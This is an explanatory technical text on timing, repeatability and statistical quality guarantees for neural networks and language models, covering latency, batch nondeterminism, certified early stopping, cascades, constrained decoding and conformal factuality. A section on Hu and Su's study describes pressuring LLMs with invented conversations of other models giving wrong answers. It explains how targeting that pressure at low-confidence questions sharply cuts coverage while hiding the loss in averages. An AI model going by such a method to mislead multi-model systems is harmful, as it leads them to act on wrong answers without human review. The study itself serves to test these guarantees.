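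These results assume a delay of 33.3 milliseconds. The detector behind them took 29.9 milliseconds on average, but one frame in ten took longer than 37.3 milliseconds. Prediction also can't reveal a child who was hidden behind a van when the sensor made its last observation.

Common benchmarks still omit delay. *SPARK* (2026) notes that nuScenes, a widely used driving benchmark, does not measure it. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a version of average precision that accounts for delay. Scores that include delay depend on the computer as well as the model, so a developer has to measure them again on the car's hardware.

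### How long can one answer take?

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on given hardware, for any input and any starting state of the hardware. Engineers can estimate an upper limit by working out the most time each instruction could take and finding the slowest path through the program. Measurements give only a lower limit, because a slower run may still be possible.

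Many neural networks perform the same multiplications for every input, which makes their running time easier to analyze. The amount of work in the steps around the network can vary much more. A detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for one object and then removes duplicates by comparing pairs of boxes. With 100 boxes there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Capping the number of boxes limits the time but may cause the detector to miss a real pedestrian in a crowded scene.

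Driving software can be slowest when the most objects are around the car. *ADPerf* (2025) measured two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found that processing time rose with the number of detected objects. Autoware's detection took 128.1 milliseconds on average, long enough for a car at 30 meters per second to travel 3.8 meters. The system dropped 6.8% of the LiDAR scans.

Shared hardware makes the worst-case running time much harder to bound. Processor cores often share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Another program can push the detector's data out of the cache or keep the connection to main memory busy. An analyst who assumes the greatest possible interference at every step gets a bound far above the usual running time. GPUs are even harder to analyze, because they run thousands of operations in parallel and manufacturers don't publish all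 the details of how GPUs order the work.

Heat can slow every program on a chip at once, because a hot chip lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. SMIRK's slowest frame took 51.6 milliseconds in testing. At half the clock speed, it could take 103.2 milliseconds and miss the deadline. Engineers may also lower the clock speed deliberately, since a slower chip can run at a lower voltage and use less energy per operation. A drone can save battery power this way, but its detections will arrive later.

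Researchers often report the 95th percentile of processing time, which 5% of frames exceed. At ten frames a second, an average of one frame every two seconds takes longer than the reported time. A long sequence of frames without a missed deadline is weaker evidence than the rule of three implies, because the rule assumes that frames are independent and a hot chip slows many in a row.

Engineers can make timing more predictable by reserving cores and memory for the detector and fixing a clock speed that the cooling system can sustain. They can also set a timer that starts a simpler response if the detector misses its deadline. They then need to guarantee a time limit only for the timer and the simpler response, which are much easier to analyze than the network.

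### When more reasoning doesn't help

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning budget limits how many tokens they can use for these steps. On difficult mathematics and programming problems, a larger budget usually raises accuracy, but the gains tend to shrink as the budget grows. At 20 milliseconds per token, 10,000 tokens take more than three minutes, but a driver or surgeon may need the answer much sooner.

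If the budget runs out before the model reaches an answer, the computation may be wasted. A system can make the model interruptible by stopping its reasoning and prompting it to answer immediately. Longer reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer, so more time doesn't always improve quality.

Another way to use a budget is to generate several answers and take a majority vote. The table shows an invented test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model answers 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly on each attempt. Each question has two possible answers, and the model's attempts are independent.

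| Votes per question | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 15.4% | 57.7% |

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model favors. A few votes help overall, but with many votes the harm on hard questions outweighs the benefit on easy ones. Votes tend to split about 80 to 20 on easy questions and 60 to 40 on hard ones, so a system could decline to answer when the vote is close. This would not catch errors on a kind of question that the model gets wrong 95% of the time, because the vote would not be close.

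### The same question on a busier server

A language model can also give different answers to the same request because other people are using the same server. This can happen even when engineers remove deliberate randomness by making the model choose the most probable token at every step.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that a server can return different results for the same request mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process several requests together in a batch. The server would return the same result for the same batch every time, but a user can't control who else sends a request at that moment. The company argued that this variation matters more than the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish, which is a common explanation for the different results.

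*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Suppose the model has to add four numbers for each request. With one request, the GPU may split the sum between two processing units and calculate (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, it may have each unit calculate whole sums from left to right, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The two results can differ because of rounding.

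The common 16-bit format BF16 makes such differences large. Just above 1, the numbers it can store are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found a case where such errors changed a word. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Every later word depends on the earlier ones, so one changed word can change the reasoning and the final answer.

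The experiments ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and the models always chose the most probable token. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500 problems. FP16 is another 16-bit format with finer steps, and FP32 uses 32 bits.

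| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two models, which reason at length, varied most. The largest figure, 9.15 points, is equivalent to only two or three of 30 problems. The spread on MATH500 was small, even though with BF16 the first model's text differed between combinations on more than 90% of those problems, compared with 2.2% with FP32. The length of its answers to the same AIME'24 problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. A reasoning budget that is sufficient on one server may therefore be too small on another.

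### What repeatable answers cost

Yuan and colleagues report that using FP32 throughout makes changes in the answers rare but doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as consistent. Neither method guarantees identical answers, because 32-bit arithmetic still rounds.

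Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the order of additions in every sum, regardless of batch size. This removes the effect of batch size but prevents the GPU from using the fastest method for each batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the lab's version took 61.5% longer than normal processing, while the version in SGLang, a program for running language models, took 34% longer on average. In one 50-trial test, normal processing gave 18 different outputs and the fixed order gave one.

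Providing repeatable answers to some users can slow down responses for users who don't need them. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a server was handling ten ordinary requests when an eleventh required a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method for repeatable answers, and tokens generated per second fell by 56%.

Zhao and colleagues found a faster method than fixing the order of every sum. Most fast GPU routines give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system, CoRun, therefore processes each prompt separately, then adds dummy requests to keep the batch size constant while it generates the answers. In one test, generating the next token for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard routines, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with a fixed order for every sum. The guarantee of identical results applies only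 to one combination of model, hardware and software.

Besides changing the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into different pieces or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, gave identical token scores despite such changes. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind, and both vLLM configurations failed all 90 comparisons in which only the splitting of the prompt changed. A team therefore has to test repeatability with its own model, even if the software offers a repeatable mode.

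Qin and colleagues give a stricter definition of repeatability. With the same model and setup, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random choices must produce identical scores and tokens, however the server schedules them. They built a system, Vosti, and used computer-checked proofs to show it meets this definition, assuming components such as the GPU compiler work correctly. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 test comparisons. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable mode, but more slowly than SGLang's.

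A repeatable system can still give the same wrong answer every time. Repeatability does help engineers reproduce a failure and test a correction. Safety-critical systems need deterministic processing so that investigators can reproduce a dangerous output, although *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against it altogether. But repeatability can also hide how close the model came to a different answer. A model that always prints "have" may have given it a probability only a hundredth of a percentage point higher than "know", so engineers should also test the model with different batch sizes and random choices.

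## Can a minimum quality be guaranteed on a limited budget?

A network that exits early, or a language model that cuts its reasoning short, saves time but gives some worse answers than the full computation would have given. Engineers can limit this harm statistically. They choose a tolerated loss α and a failure probability δ, then look for the fastest stopping rule that satisfies

P(average loss compared with the full computation ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

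The probability is over the choice of calibration set. Nothing in this formula concerns time, so a deadline needs a guarantee of its own.

### Testing exit thresholds in order

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) used the ordered version of Learn then Test to find such a rule for language models. The method works for any early-exit network. For a classifier, engineers can set the loss to 1 when the early answer is wrong and the full network's answer is right, and to 0 otherwise. They test the confidence thresholds for early exit in order, from most to least cautious, each at level δ, and use the last one that passes before the first failure. If none passes, they run the full network on every input.

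The fixed order removes the need to correct for testing many thresholds. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true loss is above α only if it certifies the earliest such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ.

The table describes an invented classifier whose full network takes 10 milliseconds. It lists the number of harmful exits among 1,000 calibration images and a 95% upper limit on their true rate, calculated in two ways.

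| Exit threshold | Average time | Harmful exits | Limit from Hoeffding's bound | Limit from the exact binomial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 ms | 2 | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 6 ms | 5 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 5 ms | 8 | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 4 ms | 15 | 5.4% | 2.3% |

If engineers tolerate a loss of 2%, the exact test certifies the 90% threshold, which halves the average time. Hoeffding's bound certifies no threshold, so the full network has to run on every image. The bound adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) however rare the harm is, and with 1,000 images that is 3.9 percentage points, more than the tolerated loss. To certify a loss of 1%, Hoeffding's bound would require about 15,000 images without a harmful exit, while the exact test would require about 300. The exact test works only when each loss is 0 or 1. For losses in between, engineers can use other bounds tighter than Hoeffding's,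 as Schuster and colleagues did.

In one language model, each token can exit at a different layer. Loss can be defined in two ways. The first measures how much the text generated with early exits differs from the full model's text, which requires no labels but penalizes harmless rewording. The second measures how much worse the early-exit text matches reference answers written by people. With a tolerance of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model used an average of 1.73 of its 8 decoder layers to summarize news articles and ran an estimated 3.5 times as fast. On questions with short answers, it ran 1.6 times as fast.

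The faster summaries needed about twice as many arithmetic operations per token in the decoder, because the confidence check computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary after each layer. The chip can do much of this in parallel, which saves time but not necessarily energy.

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, made the method less cautious by counting the benefits of early exits as well as the harm. If early exits make 3% of answers wrong and correct another 2%, the net loss is 1%. They assume that later exits are better on average, though not for every input. With 100 calibration images and a 5% limit on the loss, four ImageNet classifiers evaluated about 46% fewer layers on average, with 90% confidence that the loss stayed within the limit. When the guarantee only had to hold on average over calibration sets, the classifiers evaluated about 61% fewer layers.

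Early exits can also make a model's confidence scores less reliable without changing its labels, which matters if a run-time monitor uses those scores. Jazbec and colleagues applied the same procedure to the Brier score. For a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, a 5% tolerance on label quality cut the average exit layer by 34%, while a 5% tolerance on the Brier score cut it by 14%. With 1% tolerances, the reductions were 6% for label quality and zero for the Brier score. The two tolerances are on different scales, but the comparison suggests that a system relying on its confidence scores can save less computation.

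### How much reasoning can a model skip?

For reasoning models, the budget is the number of tokens. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, interrupt a model at set points and ask for a provisional answer. In one example, the model had to work out how old Allen would be in ten years, and the right answer was 109. It answered 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and 109 from 512 onward. It reasoned for 1,060 tokens in all, so the second half of its reasoning did not change the answer.

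Dong and colleagues call a question lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but does not with shortened reasoning. They certified two kinds of stopping rule at α = δ = 5%. One gives every question the same token budget. The other uses a small classifier to decide whether stopping is safe, based on features of the provisional answers such as their confidence and how often they repeat. The table shows how many tokens each rule saved on some of the 15 combinations of model and test.

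| Model and questions | Accuracy of full reasoning | Saved by a fixed budget | Saved by the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 96.8% | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 92.2% | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 82.3% | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 63.0% | 4.7% | 19.2% |

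The fixed budget does well on the mixed academic questions partly because of how the loss is defined. Cutting reasoning short does not add to the loss if full reasoning would have given a wrong answer anyway. Depending on the model, full reasoning gets 18% to 41% of these questions wrong, and the fixed budget cuts short every long one among them. On the graduate-level questions, some correct answers appear only after 6,000 tokens or more, and a single budget has to be long enough to reach them.

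The saving also depended on the statistical test. When Dong and colleagues replaced the exact test with Hoeffding's bound, the learned rule's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%. Even the exact test needs at least 59 calibration questions to certify a loss of at most 5%, in line with the rule of three.

A guarantee relative to the full model can still allow many wrong answers. If full reasoning is wrong on 37% of questions and stopping early adds at most 5 percentage points, the error rate can be as high as 42%. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) instead measures errors against the correct answers. It limits the share of questions on which the model stops because it is confident but gives a wrong answer. Questions on which the model never becomes confident don't count toward this limit.

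Wang and colleagues also stop the model when a question looks unsolvable. Their rule ends an attempt if the model's confidence falls below a schedule that rises as the reasoning continues. A separate limit applies to the harm from abandoning questions the model would have solved. Stopping early saved many tokens when at least half the questions were beyond the model, but few when most were solvable. They set the two thresholds one after the other, and concede that the limit on confident errors could fail if the second threshold stopped more solvable questions than unsolvable ones.

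### When the questions change

Certificates for early stopping rely on future cases coming from the same population as the calibration cases. Dong and colleagues calibrated a fixed budget and a learned rule on one set of questions and used them on another. Both exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 such transfers. In the worst cases, they lost 51% and 45% of the questions, respectively. Most failures occurred when the new questions needed longer reasoning. The learned rule adapts to each question, but it was no more robust than the fixed budget.

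Recalibrating on the new questions brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 transfers. But an operator first has to detect the change, and can't do so from the early answers alone because the stopping rule keeps the model from producing the final answer needed for comparison. The operator therefore has to let the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers. Auditing one request in 100 this way takes about 1% of the computation needed for full reasoning on every request, plus the work of labeling the sample.

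### Cascades with a dependable last stage

A cascade runs separate models in sequence, starting with a fast one. *IDK Cascades* (2017) proposed adding a small classifier to a fast model so that it can return "I don't know" (IDK) and pass the input to a slower model. The last stage, which can be a large network or a person, always has to give an answer.

*Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines* (Baruah, Burns and colleagues, 2022) describes each classifier by its longest running time and the probability that it gives an answer. In one example, the last classifier takes 10 units of time, and a faster one takes 5 and answers 60% of inputs. Running the faster one first reduces the average time from 10 units to 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9, but it raises the longest time from 10 to 15 because both classifiers run on the other 40% of inputs.

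When classifiers succeed independently of each other, a simple rule gives the best order. Running A before B takes an average of *C*_A + (1 − *P*_A)*C*_B, and the reverse takes *C*_B + (1 − *P*_B)*C*_A. The first is smaller if

*C*_A/*P*_A < *C*_B/*P*_B,

so classifiers should run in order of time divided by success probability. A classifier whose ratio exceeds the running time of the last stage should be left out. For example, a classifier that takes 3 units and answers 20% of inputs has a ratio of 15, and adding it to the cascade above raises the average from 9 to 9.4.

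A hard deadline limits the total running time of all stages, because every stage may have to run. The order doesn't affect this total, so engineers first choose a set of classifiers that fits within the deadline and then apply the same rule. If a third classifier takes 2 units and answers 22% of inputs, the best cascade depends on the deadline.

| Deadline | Best cascade (running times) | Average time | Longest time |
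|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 2, then 10 | 9.8 | 12 |
| 15 | 5, then 10 | 9.0 | 15 |
| 17 | 5, then 2, then 10 | 8.9 | 17 |

Classifiers that use the same image often fail together, which makes the second one less useful. Even a camera and a microphone can fail together, for instance when a barrier hides a vehicle and muffles its sound. If one classifier answers 60% of inputs and another answers those and a further 20%, the second answers 80% of all inputs but only half of those the first could not. Partial overlap is more common, and Abdelzaher, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Scheduling IDK classifiers with arbitrary dependences*, measure it from data and find the best order for the classifiers. Baruah, Burns and Davis (2023), in *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades*, offer cascades whose average time rises only within set bounds if the measurements are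 wrong.

These methods guarantee timing, provided that the longest running times are correct, but they guarantee much less about quality. Abdelzaher and colleagues point out that a classifier "succeeds" when it is confident enough to answer, even if the answer is wrong. If a fast classifier answers 60% of inputs, and 2% of those answers are wrong where the last stage would have been right, the cascade misclassifies an additional 1.2% of all inputs. Engineers can limit these errors by treating the whole cascade as one early-exit model and testing its confidence thresholds on calibration data. *Fast yet Safe* applies a similar approach to a small language model that drafts text for a larger one to check.

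### Choosing a network and a power setting together

A cascade follows a fixed plan, but the computer's speed can change from one input to the next. ALERT, a scheduler by Wan, Santriaji and colleagues (2019), chooses a network and a power limit for each input. Users can set a deadline and ask for either the lowest energy use at a given accuracy or the highest accuracy within a given energy budget.

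ALERT starts from a table of how long each network takes at each power limit on an otherwise idle computer. After every input, it divides the actual time by the time in the table. If the last few inputs took 1.5 times as long as expected, it assumes that every combination is now about 1.5 times slower, including those it hasn't used recently. It also tracks how much this factor fluctuates, and calculates each combination's probability of meeting the deadline. The expected accuracy is then

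P(on time) × accuracy of the network + P(late) × accuracy of a backup answer.

With an ordinary network the backup is a random guess, and with an anytime network it is the latest intermediate answer.

Suppose a large network is 98% accurate and has a 97% chance of finishing in time, while a small one is 95% accurate and has a 99.9% chance. Ignoring the backup answers, the large network is slightly better, giving a correct answer in time in 95.1% of cases, compared with 94.9% for the small one. If another program makes timing less predictable and the chances of finishing in time fall to 95% and 99.5%, the small network is better, at 94.5% compared with 93.1%.

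In tests on image and language tasks, ALERT used over 13% less energy, or made 27% fewer errors, than methods that adjust only the network or only the power. It came within 3% of the energy use and 2% of the error of an ideal scheduler given all information in advance. Its calculations and switching took 0.6% to 1.7% of the time for each input.

Wan and colleagues state that ALERT's guarantees are probabilistic. At ten frames a second, even a 99.9% chance of being on time means one late frame every 100 seconds on average. The scheduler also can't react to a sudden slowdown until at least one input has been slow to process. Its accuracy figures are fixed averages from training, so it would detect a slowdown caused by a hot chip but not a loss of accuracy caused by fog.

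### Combining a quality limit with a deadline

A certified exit threshold can conflict with a deadline. If too few calibration cases are available, the procedure falls back to the full computation, which protects quality but takes the longest. If the system cuts off slow computations at the deadline, it returns answers that the certificate doesn't cover. When the loss is 0 or 1 and the deadline cuts off a share *m* of inputs, the average loss can exceed the tolerance α and reach as much as α + *m*. For example, with a 2% tolerance and 3% of inputs cut off, the average loss can be as high as 5%.

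Engineers can avoid this conflict by making the cut-off part of the rule they test. A certified token budget limits both the quality loss and the length of the reasoning. Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the mixed academic questions and found that the slowest tenth of responses took more than 139 seconds with full reasoning, more than 63 seconds with the learned rule and more than 48 seconds with the fixed budget. The fixed budget helps most with the slowest responses because those are the ones it cuts. Turning a token limit into a time limit still requires a bound on the time per token, which depends on the server's load.

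If no budget passes the test, the data don't support both the quality target and the deadline. Engineers then need a faster computer, a better small model or a looser target.

### Paying for the safeguards

Uncertainty estimates and monitors use the same processor, battery and memory as the model they check. Suppose one network takes 15 milliseconds to run, and the system estimates uncertainty by running an ensemble of five in sequence. The ensemble takes 75 milliseconds, which meets a 100-millisecond deadline. If the chip overheats and halves its clock speed, a single network takes 30 milliseconds and the ensemble takes 150. The system can then meet the deadline only by running fewer networks, which makes its uncertainty estimate worse.

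Running the other four networks only when the first network's confidence is low reduces the average time but, as with early exits, not the longest time. If this happens on 10% of frames, the average is 21 milliseconds at full speed. Fog can raise the average, to 51 milliseconds if the first network's confidence is low on 60% of frames. The other networks also never check mistakes that the first one makes with high confidence.

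If a system may have to switch from an ensemble to a single network, engineers should calibrate both in advance, because a confidence threshold for the ensemble is not valid for the single network. Testing each at half the permitted failure probability gives a guarantee for both together. For a 5% loss, each then needs at least 72 calibration cases without a loss, instead of 59. The cases for the single network should come from the conditions in which it will run. For example, if the chip overheats mainly on sunny afternoons, they should come mainly from driving on sunny afternoons, not from an average sample of driving.

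Some safeguards need so little extra computation that they can be left running. In tests by Dong and colleagues, asking for provisional answers at every checkpoint added only 0.8% to 7.2% to the reasoning tokens when the server could reuse its stored calculations. But if a provider charges for resending the earlier reasoning, at a quarter of the price of new text, frequent checks on the arithmetic questions cancel the learned rule's 50.6% saving.

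Some schedulers divide tasks into mandatory and optional parts. Engineers can do the same by reserving time for a small network and its monitor first, then using whatever remains for a larger network or an ensemble. When resources run short, the system then loses accuracy before it loses the ability to detect its own errors.

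## What can be guaranteed for language models and other generative models?

A pedestrian detector assigns one of a few labels, and engineers can count how often the label is right. A language model that summarizes a patient's records can produce an unlimited number of different texts. Many would be good summaries, and two doctors may disagree about whether one leaves out something important. The model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same records can produce a good summary on one run and a bad one on the next. Even without this randomness, the text can change when the server is under heavier load.

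Longer outputs are more likely to contain errors. If summaries make 20 claims each, and each claim independently has a 98% chance of being correct, about a third of the summaries will contain at least one error.

Conformal prediction is hard to apply to generated text because a set of all the acceptable texts would be too large to read. Scores based on how often an answer appears also fail. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, point out that nearly every program a model writes is a unique string, so the reference solution almost never appears among its samples. They instead count how many programs the model writes before one passes its tests. Coverage then can't usefully exceed the share of problems the model solves within its sample limit, so a model that solves 70% can't meet a 90% target.

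Engineers can guarantee the form of an output much more easily than its content.

### Forcing the output into a valid form

A hospital's ordering software may accept a prescription only in a fixed format, with a drug, a number and a unit. Constrained decoding makes a language model follow such a format. Before the model chooses each token, a program called a parser finds the tokens that could not lead to a valid output and sets their probabilities to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

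If the parser is correct and the model finishes its output, the output has a valid form, however badly the model was trained. If the model reaches its length limit before finishing, the software may receive an incomplete prescription.

The parser may also contain bugs. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests tools that enforce formats for JSON, a common way of writing structured data. It measures each tool's compliance rate, the share of the formats it accepts that its outputs obey in tests. A tool that accepts 90 formats but produces valid outputs for only 81 has a compliance rate of 90%. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that even carefully engineered, peer-reviewed systems have let invalid outputs through or blocked valid ones. It provides a computer-checked proof for the core of one such algorithm, GreatGramma, and lists the proof's assumptions.

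A correct parser can still distort the model's output probabilities, because it checks only whether each token is valid so far. Suppose the only valid commands for an infusion pump are "hold" and "increase by 1". The model starts with "hold" 30% of the time and "increase" 70% of the time, but after "increase" it writes "by 1" only 1% of the time and otherwise writes something invalid. Without constraints, 98% of the valid commands it writes are "hold". Constrained decoding forces it to write "by 1" after "increase", so it writes "increase by 1" 70% of the time.

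*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and Van den Broeck, 2026) reduces this distortion by training a small correction that uses the parser's state to adjust the probabilities. Decoding with this correction is almost as fast as ordinary constrained decoding. Always choosing the most probable valid token doesn't solve the problem, because it can still lead to a valid but unsuitable continuation (*GrammarRL*, 2026). In the pump example, this method would choose "increase" every time.

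According to *Constrained Decoding* (2026), constraints can improve answers by removing invalid ones, but they help the reasoning before an answer only under further conditions. It therefore seems safer to constrain only the final answer.

None of this guarantees that the content is correct. A grammar that restricts a dose to between 0 and 10 milligrams can't determine whether 4 milligrams suits this patient. Some methods, such as *AGDecode* (2026), also enforce context-dependent rules, for example that a program uses only variables it has defined. But *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a valid database query can still retrieve the wrong data, and that a correctly formatted answer can be false.

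### Plans that satisfy hard constraints

Engineers can write the requirements for a robot's path, such as a minimum distance from every obstacle, as equations rather than as a grammar. A flow-matching model can turn random numbers into a path by changing them in small steps, in directions a neural network learned from example paths. The result usually resembles those examples, but nothing prevents it from crossing an obstacle.

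Earlier methods often moved the unfinished path to the nearest valid one after every step. Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, argue that this is needlessly strict, because only the final path has to be valid. Their method, developed at MIT, repeats three operations:

1. Take the network's normal step and predict the final path, *x̄*, from there.
2. Find the path *x* that minimizes *C*(*x*) + *c*‖*x* − *x̄*‖² while satisfying the constraints *h*(*x*) ≤ 0. Here *C* is a cost, such as the distance left to the target, and *c* controls how close *x* stays to the prediction.
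3. Adjust the unfinished path so that it leads toward *x*.

At the last step there is nothing left to predict, so the output is the valid path from operation 2. Li and colleagues prove that the output satisfies the constraints if any valid path exists. They assume that operation 2 succeeds, but when the obstacles are complicated, a standard solver can fail to find a valid path even if there is one.

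The table shows results from 50 simulated runs per task, with obstacles that the training data did not include.

| Method | Robot arm, runs without collision | Time per plan | Maze, runs without collision | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 6% | 0.06 s | 2% | 0.08 s |
| Correction after every step | 46% | 0.35 s | 22% | 10.4 s |
| Correction in late steps only | 76% | 0.24 s | 30% | 6.2 s |
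| HardFlow | 100% | 0.19 s | 100% | 4.1 s |

The improvement is large, but 50 runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 6%. The proof covers the plan, not the robot's actual movement. It relies on a map of the obstacles and a formula, fitted to the training data, that predicts how the robot moves. More than half of the robot-arm runs that corrected the path after every step ended in a collision, although this method should also produce a valid plan. Either the solver failed or the arm did not move as planned.

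*New method enables AI for safety-critical situations* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a factory robot whose nearly correct path hits a co-worker. HardFlow can keep the path away from a co-worker whose position it is given, but not from one who steps into the path after the robot has planned it.

### Deleting claims until the rest are true

Truth cannot be written as an equation for a solver to enforce, so a guarantee about the content of a text requires people to judge examples. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal prediction to such judgments. A vague statement works like a large prediction set. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" would be true wherever in Kentucky he was born, so it is more likely to be correct than a statement that names a town. A model can therefore make its answer safer by making it less specific, without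 listing alternatives.

The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score. The most promising score counts how many of five further answers to the same question contain the claim.
3. People check the claims in the answers to a set of calibration questions. For each question, the method finds the lowest cutoff at which all remaining claims are true and stay so at every stricter cutoff.
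4. The method chooses one of these cutoffs for all new questions, by the same rule as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cutoff and merges the rest into a text.

If the questions are exchangeable, then with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen cutoff is at least as high as the one required for the new question, so every remaining claim is true.

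Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, an older model. Only about 25% of its short biographies were free of false claims. The method raised this to about 80% by deleting roughly half of the claims. On general questions and on mathematics, about 75% of the answers were correct before any deletions. To raise that by 15 percentage points, the method deleted about a quarter of the claims on the general questions and a tenth on the mathematics. It would probably delete fewer claims from a more accurate model's answers.

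They had only 50 questions of each kind and calibrated on half of them. With 25 calibration questions and an 80% target, Vovk's formula gives a 9% chance that the true rate is below 70%.

The guarantee doesn't cover what the text leaves out. An empty answer contains no false claims, so the method can always reach its target by deleting everything. In the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method kept his jobs and books but removed his date of birth. A similar deletion could be dangerous in a medical summary. If the model has low confidence in a claim about a penicillin allergy, the method may delete it, and the summary would still count as fully correct.

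Deletion can also break an argument by removing a step that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining claims also be coherent.

### Coverage under peer pressure

In some systems, several language models read each other's answers before deciding. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tested how this affects a coverage guarantee. Hu and Su gave four open models multiple-choice questions to answer alone and set a threshold for 90% coverage. Then they repeated the questions after an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, with lines such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)."

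Coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%. When the other models disagreed or all gave the right answer, it rose to about 94%.

A company that monitors average coverage might not notice a much larger loss on some questions. When Hu and Su combined the four models' probabilities and applied pressure only on the 10% of questions with the least confident answers, coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. They did not need to know the right answers to choose these questions.

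Hu and Su also tested a rule that lets the system act alone if its prediction set contains only one answer and otherwise refers the question to a person. In 12.1% of the cases where pressure changed the combined system's preferred answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer without consulting anyone. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, the figure was 71.4%.

Reweighting the calibration set doesn't help because the questions haven't changed, so every weight is 1. Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system then acted alone on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% originally. This remedy also requires engineers to know in advance what kind of pressure to expect. A simpler remedy is to compute the prediction set from an answer the model gives before it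 reads the other models' answers. The original guarantee then still applies, but the system loses whatever the models could have learned from each other.

Pressure affects some models much more than others. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B but fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. All the tested models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how far coverage would fall for the strongest ones.

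### Checking the output instead of the model

Checking a model's finished output can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the model works. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's language model, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

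Claude can write a false step as fluently as a true one, but Lean rejects false steps, so mathematicians can know that the theorem is true without trusting Claude or reading 17 million lines.

They do have to trust the statement, which is that if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. A person has to confirm that the Lean version means this and that it uses the standard definition of ζ. It is easy to get such a statement wrong. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

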